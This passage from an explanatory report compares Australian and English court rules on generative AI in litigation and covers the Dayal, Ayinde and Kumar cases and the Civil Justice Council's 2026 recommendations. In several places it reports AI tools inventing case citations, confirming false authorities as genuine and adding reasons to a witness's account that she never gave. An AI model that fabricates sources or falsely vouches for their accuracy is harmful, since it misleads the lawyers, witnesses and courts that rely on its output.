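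The person responsible for the case may now enter such material if satisfied that it will stay in a controlled environment whose supplier is bound to keep it confidential, that nobody will use it outside the case (unless the law requires or permits otherwise), and that nobody will train a model on it. A free public chatbot will usually fail this test, but a system that a law firm runs under its own contract may pass, depending on the contract's terms.

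### Why the court chose prohibitions

Bell told the profession that he wanted to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of legal practice, as Neilson reported in *‘Not a substitute’* (2024). He also confirmed that the bans apply to both open and closed AI systems. This fits their purpose, because a closed system solves the confidentiality problem but can still reword a witness's evidence. Lawyers who break the ban on AI in evidence risk contempt proceedings, and the court can reject the material.

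In November 2025, Bell's *Use of Generative AI* (2025) opened a review of the note and invited submissions until 18 December. The review was still under way in June 2026, according to a list of Australian rules in the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, Williams, Roe and colleagues' *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model* (2026) still described the 2025 rules as current. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) adopted the note from 12 January 2026. Both the Local Court and the District Court adopted it along with any later amendments, so any changes Bell makes will apply in those courts too.

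### The Federal Court's practice note

The Federal Court of Australia's judges discussed in 2024 and 2025 whether to issue guidance on generative AI, according to the court's *Notice to the Profession* (2026). Chief Justice Debra Mortimer made a public statement in March 2025, and the court consulted externally before she issued its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) on 16 April 2026.

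The court accepts that generative AI can make litigation more efficient, cut legal costs and improve access to justice. It expects people who use AI to have a basic understanding of its limits and risks, to act within their existing duties, and to disclose their use if the court asks. The note applies to everyone who appears before the court or files documents, including witnesses and non-parties who produce documents under subpoena.

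| Document or task | Supreme Court of New South Wales | Federal Court of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Witness statement or affidavit | AI may not generate or reword it, and the document must state that nobody used AI that way | AI may assist, but the content must reflect the witness's own knowledge, and some uses need disclosure |
| Expert report | AI only with prior permission | No permission needed, but some uses need disclosure |
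| Written argument | AI allowed if the author verifies the references in the document | AI allowed if the responsible person has checked the content |
| Documents obtained by compulsion | Only in a system that meets three conditions | Existing restrictions apply to any AI tool |

**Witness evidence.** A witness in the Federal Court may use AI to help prepare an affidavit, but the affidavit must reflect the witness's own recollection, knowledge or experience. The court also points out that falsifying evidence is a crime. Letting a chatbot remove a witness's doubt from her statement would be wrong here too, but only because the statement would no longer match what she remembers. It would be acceptable for a chatbot to turn her interview notes into an accurate statement.

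The party must disclose the use of AI in three situations. The first is where AI summarised or analysed information that a witness relies on for a fact or opinion, for example if an accountant based her evidence on a chatbot's summary of 5,000 invoices. The second is where AI created images, video or sound for the court, which the note allows only in "highly special circumstances". The third is any other use that might reasonably be expected to affect whether the evidence is admissible or how the court assesses it.

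The disclosure goes at the start of the document and should state concisely where and how the party used AI. It prevents the court and other parties from being misled about how the evidence was prepared. The court also plans to use the disclosures to learn how people use AI before it next reviews the note.

The note makes disclosure mandatory in fewer cases than Williams and colleagues suggest. They describe it as mandatory whenever somebody uses generative AI to prepare evidence, but using a chatbot to put an affidavit's paragraphs into date order would probably not meet any of the three conditions. However, the last condition requires lawyers to predict what a judge would consider important, so a cautious lawyer will disclose more than the note strictly requires.

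In the Federal Court, an expert report must contain the expert's own opinion and reasoning. Experts may use AI without permission, but they must disclose using it to analyse the underlying material. A separate practice note on expert evidence imposes its own disclosure duties. Unlike in New South Wales, experts do not automatically have to attach their prompts and settings.

In the Federal Court, parties need not disclose that they used AI in submissions unless the court asks. But the court expects the person responsible for a document to have confirmed that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and that any evidence the document refers to exists and is likely to be admissible. This expectation also applies to pleadings, chronologies and lists of documents, and covers more kinds of document than the New South Wales verification. However, the other side does not see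 these checks and may never learn that AI wrote the argument.

The Federal Court has no equivalent of the New South Wales rule against checking solely with AI. However, it warns that a tool may confirm that information is accurate "even when it is not", so a lawyer who relied on such an answer would have little excuse.

**Confidential documents.** Restrictions on confidential, privileged or compelled documents still apply when someone puts them into an AI tool, and the court warns that even a secure tool may not be enough. For example, a law firm's private system might summarise the other side's documents in one case, and a colleague might later use the summary to advise a different client. The firm would then have used the documents for a second purpose, even though nothing had leaked to the public. The court acknowledges that lawyers may find it "quite difficult" to be certain about such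 limits, and suggests that this difficulty may be a reason not to use the tool.

**Disclosure by order and the consequences of breach.** Besides the three situations above, the court can use its general powers over procedure to order disclosure whenever it thinks it appropriate. Anyone who uses AI in a case should therefore be able to tell the court which tool they used, how and why. Williams and colleagues advise lawyers to keep the prompts, the outputs and the name of the tool. People who breach the note can expect consequences "including adverse costs orders" and questions about whether they met their legal and professional obligations. The note sets no fixed penalty.

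### Why the two notes differ

New South Wales regulates how people produce evidence, because a judge who reads a finished statement cannot tell which words came from the witness. The Federal Court mainly considers whether the evidence is accurate and the witness's own, and asks how it was produced only where that could affect its weight. In its notice, the court says it aims to balance the administration of justice with the responsible adoption of new technology.

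The New South Wales rule is easier to state than the Federal Court's, but it may be getting harder to obey. The Federal Circuit and Family Court observed in May 2026 that AI is "increasingly embedded in commonly used software", including drafting tools. A witness whose word processor offers to improve her sentences may accept a suggestion without realising that she has used generative AI, and then sign a statement that none was used. The Federal Court's rule avoids this problem, but it leaves the decision about what to disclose to the people with the most reason to say nothing. The scarcity of declarations in Canada's Federal Court suggests that many of them will not disclose their use of AI.

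### The other Australian courts

The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia handles most family law cases and many migration cases. Its *FCFCOA Practice Direction*, issued on 29 May 2026, requires only expert witnesses to disclose AI use without being asked. Anyone else must be able to explain, on request, which tool they used and how they checked its output. The court prohibits entering compelled or suppressed information into AI tools, partly because publishing details that identify a family in a family law case is a crime. This prohibition closely resembles paragraph 9A in New South Wales. The court also forbids using AI in a way that perpetrates family violence, and expects a lawyer with a suitable AI tool to offer to do jobs, such as drafting a joint chronology, that the other side would have to do by hand.

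**Victoria.** The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) allows AI in all court documents under its practice note SC Gen 25, issued on 14 May 2026. Court users must verify AI content with "meaningful human control". They may not use one AI tool to confirm what another produced, but may read an original source stored inside an AI tool. They need to disclose AI use only if the court directs, but must be ready to identify the passages AI produced. The note replaced guidelines from May 2024, under which parties were ordinarily expected to tell each other about AI assistance. In one survey, only 29.1% of the Victorian lawyers had read the earlier guidelines, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*. Guidelines for judges published with the note forbid generative AI in judicial decision-making but allow approved tools for summaries, chronologies,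 research and proofreading, as Australasian Lawyer reported in *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*.

In South Australia, guidelines on generative AI have applied in six of the state's courts since 1 January 2026, following a survey that the chief justice launched in May 2025, according to the South Australian Courts' *Supreme Court issues guidelines for the use of generative AI* (2026). Cowell Clarke's *South Australian Courts Release New Guidelines on Generative AI* (2026) reports that lawyers need not volunteer that they used AI but should be able to tell a judge who asks, and that the guidelines include case studies of good and bad use. The guidelines urge particular care with evidence. Williams and colleagues report that experts may use AI only where the use is reasonably apparent and they can establish that it is reliable, and that AI is rarely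 appropriate for character references. A person who gives false or misleading evidence may face criminal charges.

The Supreme Court of Queensland's *Accuracy of References in Submissions* (2025) requires written submissions to name the individual responsible for them, not just a law firm. Lawyers who allow their name to appear tell the court that they have verified every reference, whether or not they used AI. If a cited case does not exist, the court may refer the lawyer to the regulator or require the lawyer to show cause why they should not pay costs personally. People without lawyers need only "endeavour" to get their references right, though they too risk paying costs. In New South Wales, people without lawyers have the same AI duties as lawyers. Hearsay (2025) illustrates this difference with *Gribble v Essential Energy*, a District Court case.

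**Western Australia and Tasmania.** Neither state's Supreme Court routinely requires people to disclose AI use. Western Australia's expects disclosure when the court directs it or where it is "otherwise necessary or appropriate", according to Williams and colleagues. Tasmania's guidelines, the newest, took effect on 21 October 2026. They require people to verify everything AI helped to prepare and to disclose AI use if asked, but they don't require a certificate, according to Carolino's *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* (2026). Tasmania's court may give a document less weight or disregard it, dismiss the case, order costs or report a lawyer to the state's regulator.

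Of these courts, only those in New South Wales require every witness to state that AI was not used. Members of Australia's courts and tribunals also differ in how well they understand AI and its risks, according to a Federal Court judge who described a "lack of uniformity" in August 2026 (Neilson, *‘Lack of uniformity’*, 2026).

### Dayal and the lawyers who followed

Australia's best-known case about false citations began before these practice notes existed. On 19 July 2024 a solicitor standing in for another firm represented a husband in an enforcement dispute in the Federal Circuit and Family Court. Judge Amanda Humphreys asked both sides for any cases they wanted her to read while they tried to settle. The solicitor gave her a one-page list of four cases.

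Neither the judge nor her staff could find the cases on the solicitor's list, according to extracts from her judgments in barnoldlaw's *No, Just No* (2024). The references belonged to real cases with other names. Her staff asked the solicitor for copies, but he provided none. When she asked whether he had used AI, he said the list came from LEAP, practice management software for law firms that includes an AI research tool. He had not checked its output. Humphreys arranged for the husband to get independent advice about whether to keep the solicitor for the day, which he did, and adjourned the hearing.

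The solicitor apologised unconditionally and paid the other side's solicitors for the wasted hearing. He explained that he had not fully understood how the tool worked, and asked the judge not to report him. She referred him to Victoria's legal regulator anyway, because she thought it was in the public interest for the regulator to know about such conduct as more lawyers took up AI. She said she did not intend to punish him, and she gave him the pseudonym "Mr Dayal".

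The judge's court had no rule on AI at the time, so she relied on the duties of every Victorian solicitor, including the duty not to mislead a court knowingly or recklessly. She used the AI guidelines of two other courts, both Victorian, to interpret those duties. The practice direction that her court issued in 2026 covers both parts of the solicitor's explanation. Users must not assume that a tool is reliable because it is commercial or paid for, and the court will not accept a lack of understanding as an excuse.

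On 19 August 2025, thirteen months after the hearing, the Victorian Legal Services Board restricted Mr Dayal's practice. According to its *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025), he may no longer run his own practice, work as a principal lawyer or handle trust money (money held for clients). He must work as an employee under supervision for two years, and he and his supervisor must both report to the Board every three months.

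He had headed his own firm, so this was a heavy penalty for an unchecked list of four cases. The Canadian lawyer in *Hussein* had to pay only C$100. The penalties differed largely because of who imposed them. The Canadian judge was deciding who should pay for wasted work, whereas the Board had to decide whether a solicitor who filed material without reading it could safely run a law firm and look after clients' money.

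*Dayal* quickly became a model for other referrals. In *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)* (2025), a lawyer filed documents containing non-existent cases and false quotations. The minister's lawyers urged the judge to follow *Dayal* and argued that regulators needed to learn of AI misuse as it arose, according to Hearsay's *Senior Practitioner Referred to Regulator for Incorporating Fake AI Generated Decisions*. Mondaq's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice* reports that Judge Skaros referred the lawyer to the New South Wales regulator. In August 2025 a federal judge referred a Western Australian lawyer over four citations that could not be found or did not support the client's case. The lawyer also had to refund the client and pay costs personally, as Neilson reported in *‘Legal principles are not slogans’* (2025).

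Regulators of the legal profession can deal with only a small part of the problem. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) counted 87 Australian cases involving misuse of generative AI. Lawyers were responsible in 10 of them and people representing themselves in 68. Self-represented litigants have no licence to practise that a regulator could restrict, so in most of these cases judges can respond only with measures such as costs orders, adjournments and disregarding the document.

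## England and Wales: lawyers' existing duties and the Ayinde judgment

No rule in England and Wales forbids lawyers to use AI or requires them to disclose that it helped write a legal argument. In 2026 the Civil Justice Council declined to recommend that lawyers make such disclosures. Judges rely on the professional codes, which apply whatever tools a lawyer uses.

Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, must not draft a contention they don't consider properly arguable, and must work competently. Solicitors have similar duties and remain accountable for work that other people do for them. A judge who suspects a breach can send the lawyer to a Hamid hearing, where the High Court uses its inherent power to enforce lawyers' duties to it. These hearings are named after a 2012 immigration case. The *Ayinde* judgment of 6 June 2025 came from a Hamid hearing on two unrelated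 cases before Dame Victoria Sharp, the head of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson.

### Five invented housing cases

Frederick Ayinde sued the London Borough of Haringey because it had not housed him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need for housing. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, ran his case, and a pupil (trainee) barrister wrote the grounds of claim. According to the High Court, she cited five judgments that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to provide accommodation during a review, which the Act only permits them to do.

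The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times but never received any. On 5 March, in a reply to the council that she had drafted, the law centre referred to "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them.

The council then applied for a wasted costs order. The barrister told Mr Justice Ritchie that she kept a box of photocopied cases and had dragged *El Gendi* into the document from a list. He rejected this explanation because the case did not exist and so could not have been photocopied. He could not determine whether she had used AI, but he held that putting fake cases in a pleading was improper and unreasonable whatever their source. He ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

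At the Hamid hearing, the barrister in Ayinde denied using AI tools for research, but conceded that she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in Google results. She could not produce her list of cases because she had deleted it on a senior colleague's advice. The judges thought that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and signed an untrue denial, and that either would be contempt of court.

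The judges nevertheless decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister. A summary hearing could not easily settle the facts, and the people who trained and supervised her might share the blame. She was also very junior, had a difficult home and work life, and already faced public criticism and an investigation by her regulator. The judges warned that their leniency was not a precedent. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board, and referred the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) because he had done too little after the council's letters. They cleared the paralegal who had chased the barrister for copies.

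### Forty-five citations from a client

The second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, was a claim for £89.4 million. The client did his own legal research with public AI tools, search engines and websites. His solicitor used the results without checking them, and both men put them in witness statements supporting an application to overturn an earlier order.

Mrs Justice Dias, who dealt with the application, noticed the problem herself. Her court's judicial assistant listed 45 citations, of which 18 referred to cases that do not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted or did not support the point for which they were cited. One of the invented judgments was attributed to Dias herself. This helped the solicitor, because the Divisional Court reasoned that anyone trying to deceive her would be unlikely to cite it.

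The solicitor apologised, reported himself to the SRA and stopped doing litigation. The judges accepted that he had not known the citations were false, so they did not consider him in contempt. But they found a "lamentable failure" to make basic checks and referred him and his firm to the SRA. They took no action against the client, who had also apologised, because they were concerned with the conduct of the lawyers.

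### What a court can do to a lawyer

The judges set out the court's powers, partly so that no lawyer could later claim not to know the risk.

| Response | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Public admonition | Almost never enough alone if a lawyer has filed fake material |
| Ordinary costs order | Under the court's general discretion over who pays for a case |
| Wasted costs order | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, this caused unnecessary costs, and an order is just |
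| Striking out | The filing abuses the court's process |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer files false citations |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer knew the material was false, or did not honestly believe it was true; the maximum is two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | The court has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as perverting the course of justice, which carries up to life imprisonment |

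In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, decided in May 2025, a solicitor appealed against being struck off and cited 25 cases that do not exist. The SRA pointed this out well before the hearing, but he neither withdrew the citations nor explained them, so the judge struck out his grounds of appeal.

When choosing between these responses, a court considers how the false material reached it, whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, and how much time and money other people lost. The barrister in *Ayinde* did badly on most of these points.

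The most severe penalties depend on what the lawyer knew, and most lawyers in these cases seem to have been careless or ignorant. In a 2026 case against the firm AML Legal, a solicitor admitted that he had not verified a paralegal's research and that AI tools might have been involved. Solicitor News reports that Judge Grimshaw applied *Ayinde* and declined to start contempt proceedings because the evidence did not show that the solicitors knew the material was false. A lawyer who never checks a citation is therefore less likely to be imprisoned than one who discovers it is false and files it anyway. This limit is sensible for a criminal-style penalty, but it leaves regulators to deal with nearly all AI misuse.

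### Heads of chambers and managing partners

The judges also wrote that heads of chambers (the groups in which most barristers practise), managing partners and regulators must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that every lawyer understands and follows these duties when using AI. At future Hamid hearings, the court can be expected to ask whether they have taken such measures.

The judges did not say which measures would be enough. Doughty Street Chambers' *Is Your Firm or Chambers Ready?* warns that supervisors could now face consequences. A managing partner can require checks before anything is filed, but a head of chambers has less control because most barristers are self-employed and answer for their own work.

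In *UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals and some judicial reviews (challenges to the legality of official decisions), considered a solicitor's responsibility for work he supervised. On 26 June 2025, less than three weeks after *Ayinde*, his firm had filed grounds citing four authorities that the judge could not find under the references given. The solicitor blamed a part-time trainee, who turned out to be his brother, and admitted that he had not checked the work.

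The solicitor told the tribunal that his staff had no access to AI. The judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. He could not say how many other cases his brother had worked on, and the firm's spreadsheet of who worked on each case had no entry for this one. The tribunal referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. It held that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, because the supervisor has also failed to train the junior.

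### What judges may ask

Judges have had guidance on AI since December 2023, with new editions in April and October 2025. It mainly covers judges' own use of AI, but one part concerns the people who appear before them. The April and October editions use the same wording about lawyers. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it, though this depends on context. Until the profession is used to the technology, judges may need to remind individual lawyers of their obligations and confirm that they have independently verified any research or citations from a chatbot.

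The guidance tells judges to ask litigants in person different questions. If a document looks like a chatbot's work, the judge may ask whether it is and what checks the litigant made, and explain that the litigant is responsible for it. The warning signs include unfamiliar cases, American spelling and polished text with obvious errors of substance. The October edition adds prompts left in by accident and a chatbot's refusal to answer. The judges noticed American spelling, among other things, in the *Ayinde* grounds.

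The guidance does not limit what a judge can order a lawyer to reveal. In *UK*, the case heard alongside *Munir*, the Upper Tribunal could not find a judgment called *Horleston*, and the reference given for it belonged to an equal pay case. The tribunal ordered the immigration adviser to state explicitly whether a tool such as ChatGPT had drafted the grounds. He replied "unequivocally" that none had. After checking his browsing history, he could no longer rule out AI and thought he had most likely clicked on Google's AI Mode by accident.

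The judges tried Google's AI themselves. It named the judges who had supposedly decided *Horleston*, then named different ones when the question was reworded. The only reason they did not refer the adviser was that he had already reported himself. His first answer shows a weakness in both disclosure on request and Canada's declarations, since a lawyer who doesn't realise that a search result came from AI will honestly give the wrong answer.

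### The Upper Tribunal's certificate

The Upper Tribunal had expected *Ayinde* to have more effect. Although the press and legal publications reported the judgment widely, the tribunal saw "a considerable increase" in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025. It therefore amended the claim form for judicial review. A legal representative must now confirm, in a statement of truth, that every authority cited exists, that a reader can find it using the citation given, and that it supports the point for which it is cited. A representative who signs this statement in a case with false authorities should ordinarily expect a referral to their regulator.

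Like Ontario's, this certificate applies whether or not anyone used AI, so a lawyer who is unsure whether a search engine counts as AI must make the same checks as everyone else. It requires more than Ontario's, but a filing with a false quotation might still satisfy it if the real judgment supports the point. The tribunal said it would amend other forms in the same way.

The certificate is the main exception to England's reliance on existing duties, although lawyers already had to do everything they now certify. It makes them confirm before filing that they have done so and makes a later excuse harder to believe.

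The tribunal held that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT breaches a lawyer's existing duty of client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice secret. The adviser in *UK* had uploaded Home Office decision letters to get summaries for his clients. The tribunal considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot safe for summarising such documents.

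### Referrals and the first striking-off

Several barristers have also cited cases that do not exist in immigration proceedings. According to EIN, one cited a non-existent case from ChatGPT, *Y (China)*, and then insisted that it was genuine because ChatGPT had confirmed it. The Upper Tribunal found that he had acted without integrity, honesty or competence, but had not at first known that ChatGPT could invent cases. Local Government Lawyer's *Barrister referred to Bar Standards Board for using false AI-derived precedent* reports that the tribunal referred him to the Bar Standards Board but found insufficient grounds for contempt proceedings or a police referral. *Barrister risks disciplinary action over citing ‘entirely fictitious’ AI-generated cases* (Robbie, 2025) reports that another barrister faced a possible disciplinary investigation in October 2025 over "entirely fictitious" cases.

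*AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, October 2026) reported that two people at Sarker Solicitors, an East London firm, had referred themselves to the SRA for using AI to generate grounds of appeal and a skeleton argument. Judge Keith, who had also sat in *UK and Munir*, blamed the "serious procedural irregularities" less on AI than on the solicitors' misuse of it.

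The first lawyer to face the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal over AI was Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer, meaning a lawyer from abroad whom the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates. The SRA was already prosecuting him over his criminal conviction for employing a client who had no right to work. The tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) records that the defence he filed on 12 March 2026 contained false quotations and citations. When the SRA queried them, he sent an email on 9 April admitting that he had used AI. He had also drafted that email with AI, and it contained more errors.

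Kumar said he had not meant to mislead anyone, had been ill, and lacked the expertise to check what the AI produced. He also argued that *Ayinde* did not directly apply to him because he was not a solicitor, but the tribunal rejected this because he was bound by the same code. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that the tribunal did not treat typing errors in citations as misconduct, but found his culpability for the false cases "very high". It struck him off and said either the conviction or the AI misuse would have been enough on its own.

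Few lawyers will have a record as bad as Kumar's, so his case is a poor guide to what a solicitor with one unchecked citation can expect. It does show that the tribunal will end a career over AI misuse even when, as here, the SRA has not alleged dishonesty.

### Whether the existing duties are enough

Lawyers' existing duties give courts ample power to punish invented cases, false quotations and poor supervision, without having to define AI or establish that a lawyer used it. In *Ayinde*, Ritchie could penalise the barrister without knowing where the fake cases she cited came from. In *Munir*, the Upper Tribunal thought it made no difference whether "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had inserted the errors.

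Punishment has been slow, however. Kumar lost his registration four and a half months after filing his false defence, but the SRA already had a case against him in progress. His hearing came almost fourteen months after *Ayinde* and was the tribunal's first on AI, so none of the solicitors whom judges referred in 2025 had yet appeared before it over their citations. Regulators may still have acted on referrals, since the SRA can settle less serious cases itself and barristers have a separate tribunal. But other lawyers would have had little sign of what a referral leads to. Victoria's regulator was not much quicker, taking thirteen months to restrict Mr Dayal's practice.

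The *Ayinde* warning has not prevented errors, even by well-resourced lawyers. In May 2026 the international firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA over AI hallucinations in a court case, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). In July, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported that the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal prosecutions, had cited two fake cases to the High Court. By November it had cited another, according to Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026). The court called this "unsatisfactory" but found that it did not affect the outcome.

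Personal warnings have also failed to prevent errors. Kumar made his second batch of errors in his explanation of the first. A week after Ritchie heard the *Ayinde* costs application, a colleague standing in for the same barrister told a county court that documents the barrister had written for another case also cited judgments that do not exist. The county court judge accepted assurances from the barrister and her head of chambers and did not refer her.

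The number of cases is still rising. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of them, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected cases, reached 100 cases in October.

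These numbers do not prove that a rule on AI would work better. More lawyers use AI every year, judges now know what to look for, and Canada's Federal Court has a disclosure requirement that hardly anyone obeys. But several of the English lawyers did not know that ChatGPT invents cases, or that a Google summary is AI, and heavier penalties cannot deter people who don't realise they are taking a risk. The *Ayinde* judges concluded that publishing guidance was "insufficient", and asked the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court to consider urgently what more to do. A certificate like the Upper Tribunal's suits these lawyers better than harsher penalties, because it makes them look up each case before the judge does. The Upper Tribunal's certificate began with judicial review claims, whereas the documents from Sarker Solicitors were filed in an appeal.

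## England and Wales: the Civil Justice Council's 2026 report and AI in evidence

English judges have power over a barrister who cites an invented case because barristers have professional duties. Most evidence comes from people without such duties, including witnesses who may use a chatbot to reword their statements. The Civil Justice Council's main proposals in 2026 address this gap. They come from a working group that the Council decided to set up in January 2025, with Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, as chair and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court as deputy chair, according to the Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*.

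The group had to decide whether court rules should govern the use of AI in documents that lawyers prepare. Its remit grew, at its own request, to include experts' use of AI. It did not cover litigants in person or people who deliberately use AI to put false evidence before a court.

### From the interim report to the final one

The group published its interim report on 17 February 2026 and took responses until April. It issued an update on 30 June, according to Reed Smith's *a i believe that the facts stated in this witness statement*. Respondents broadly agreed that lawyers' existing duties were enough to govern AI in pleadings and skeleton arguments, but disagreed about witness statements. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* quotes a concern that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that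 are hard to notice.

The group thought many of these concerns were not new, and it still had to consider whether statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination were enough to deal with them, Legal Futures reported in *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026).

The Civil Justice Council published its final report at the end of October, recommending new declarations for witnesses and experts. The report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, and its central test is whether AI has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of a document. The Council calls this approach functional, because it depends on what AI did to the document, and risk-based, because the rules should be stricter where AI could do more damage to the case.

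| Document | Interim proposal, February 2026 | Final recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of case, skeleton argument or other advocacy document | No declaration, if the document names the lawyer responsible | No declaration |
| Witness statement | For trial statements, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content | A witness of fact declares that AI did not generate or influence the substantive content |
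| Expert report | The expert explains any use beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | The expert declares AI use that generated or influenced the substantive content, in enough detail for others to test it |
| Lists of documents for the other side | No statement about AI | Guidance, depending on a separate review of the disclosure rules |

### Why lawyers need not declare AI use

The Council considers the lawyer's name already on a statement of case or skeleton argument to be what the court needs, because the judge then knows whom to ask and the regulator knows whom to discipline if the document is wrong. The Council gives the example of Garfield Law, a firm that uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents. The Solicitors Regulation Authority let it operate on condition that named solicitors remain accountable for the work.

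The Council also had practical objections to a declaration. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it may soon be hard to tell when and how a lawyer has used it. Declaring AI use could raise more questions for the court and add to delays. The rule would also have to specify which uses it covers, and members of the working group disagreed about whether AI legal research software should be included.

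The drawback is that the other side gets no warning. Canada's Federal Court introduced its declaration requirement largely to give that warning, but it received only three or four declarations in a year, so English litigants are probably not losing much.

The group also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name their AI tools. According to the interim report, such a requirement would have some value because the court could check that the lawyer had used a recognised and trusted product, but it might also suggest that the tool, not the lawyer, was responsible for the content. That concern is reasonable, since the Australian solicitor known as Mr Dayal answered the judge's question about AI by naming his software.

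Naming a tool is more useful when others can reproduce its output. The interim report suggested allowing publicly available machine translation for foreign-language witness statements if the party identified the tool, because the other side could then run the original through it and compare the translations.

The final report recommends a new practice direction that would bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility, and explain the existing sanctions for misusing AI. According to Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026), it does not recommend making parties apply for permission to use AI.

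### The declaration for witnesses of fact

The civil rules already say that a non-expert witness's statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. The Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial disputes, have a stricter practice direction for trial statements. A lawyer may draft the statement, but must take its content only from notes or a recording of what the witness said, and must sign a certificate.

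The Council could not see how AI could write any of the substance of such a statement without defeating the purpose of these rules. Even a lawyer who asked AI to better express what the witness had said would appear to be going too far. The interim report also pointed out that a statement prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers have to keep a record of the interview, because nobody could otherwise compare the statement with what the witness originally said.

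Under the interim proposal, the lawyer would have made the declaration. Under the final recommendation, the witness makes it. The working group's aim is "to ensure that the evidence is given in their own words", Legal Futures reports. A statement that a lawyer prepares and signs, for example to explain why the client needs more time, requires no declaration unless the lawyer is giving evidence as a witness of fact.

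Suppose a warehouse worker dictates her account of an accident to her phone, which transcribes it, and a spell-checker corrects it. She can sign the declaration. Suppose she then asks a chatbot to make the account clearer. She had said only that she opened the door and that the alarm had failed, but the chatbot writes that she opened the door because the alarm had failed. It has added a reason she never gave, so she cannot truthfully sign unless she rewrites the passage herself.

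The declaration would therefore come close to prohibiting AI-written testimony, much like the rule for affidavits in New South Wales, although the Council would not describe it that way. Carolino reports that the declaration would not stop a witness from using any particular tool. This is true only in the sense that a witness could still use a chatbot for tasks that did not affect the substance of her evidence.

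### Whether "influenced" is too vague

Lawyers have complained that it is unclear what counts as influence. According to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, they fear that the declaration could cover even routine preparation and research. The working group answers that its focus is on "the result of such use, not on the use itself or the tool".

This answers part of the objection. Under the Council's test, a witness only has to ask whether the content is still hers. If the rule depended on the tool used, she would have to work out whether her word processor contains generative AI, which she may not know.

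But the lawyers worry mostly about whether AI influenced the evidence, and the finished statement reveals little about that. For example, a solicitor might have AI build a timeline from 3,000 emails and show it to the client before she writes her statement. The client sees a meeting on 4 March and writes, in her own words, that she learned of the defect in early March. If the timeline is accurate, it has done no more than a paralegal's timeline would. If it left out an email from February, it has changed her evidence without her or her solicitor knowing, and the declaration she signs in good faith would be false.

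The interim report's wording was clearer. It listed changes that AI might make to an existing account, such as embellishing or rephrasing the witness's evidence. "Influenced" also covers whatever shaped the account before anyone wrote it down. There is a case for this breadth, because an AI summary can mislead a witness as badly as an AI rewrite can. But the witness, who has to sign, can judge whether a chatbot rewrote her sentences much more easily than she can judge what affected her memory.

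The practice direction could remove most of the doubt with a few examples, and the Council has asked for it to include guidance on preparing witness statements. If it doesn't cover timelines, AI summaries and suggested interview questions, careful solicitors will probably avoid all three, and less careful ones will include the declaration as boilerplate.

### Expert reports and *Cornwall County Council v M*

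The Council wants experts to disclose what AI did, whereas a witness of fact would state that it did nothing of substance. An expert may have good reason to rely on AI-generated material, and can do so if the report identifies and explains it. For example, an engineer might use a model to sort 10,000 photographs of cracked concrete, and the other side's engineer could test that work if she knew how he had done it. The Council also thinks that the two experts are not on an equal footing if one uses AI without disclosing it. It cites an American case, *Kohls v Ellison* (2025), in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information.

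The final report also recommends adding good practice guidelines on AI to the 2014 guidance for instructing experts in civil claims, according to the Expert Witness Institute, a professional body.

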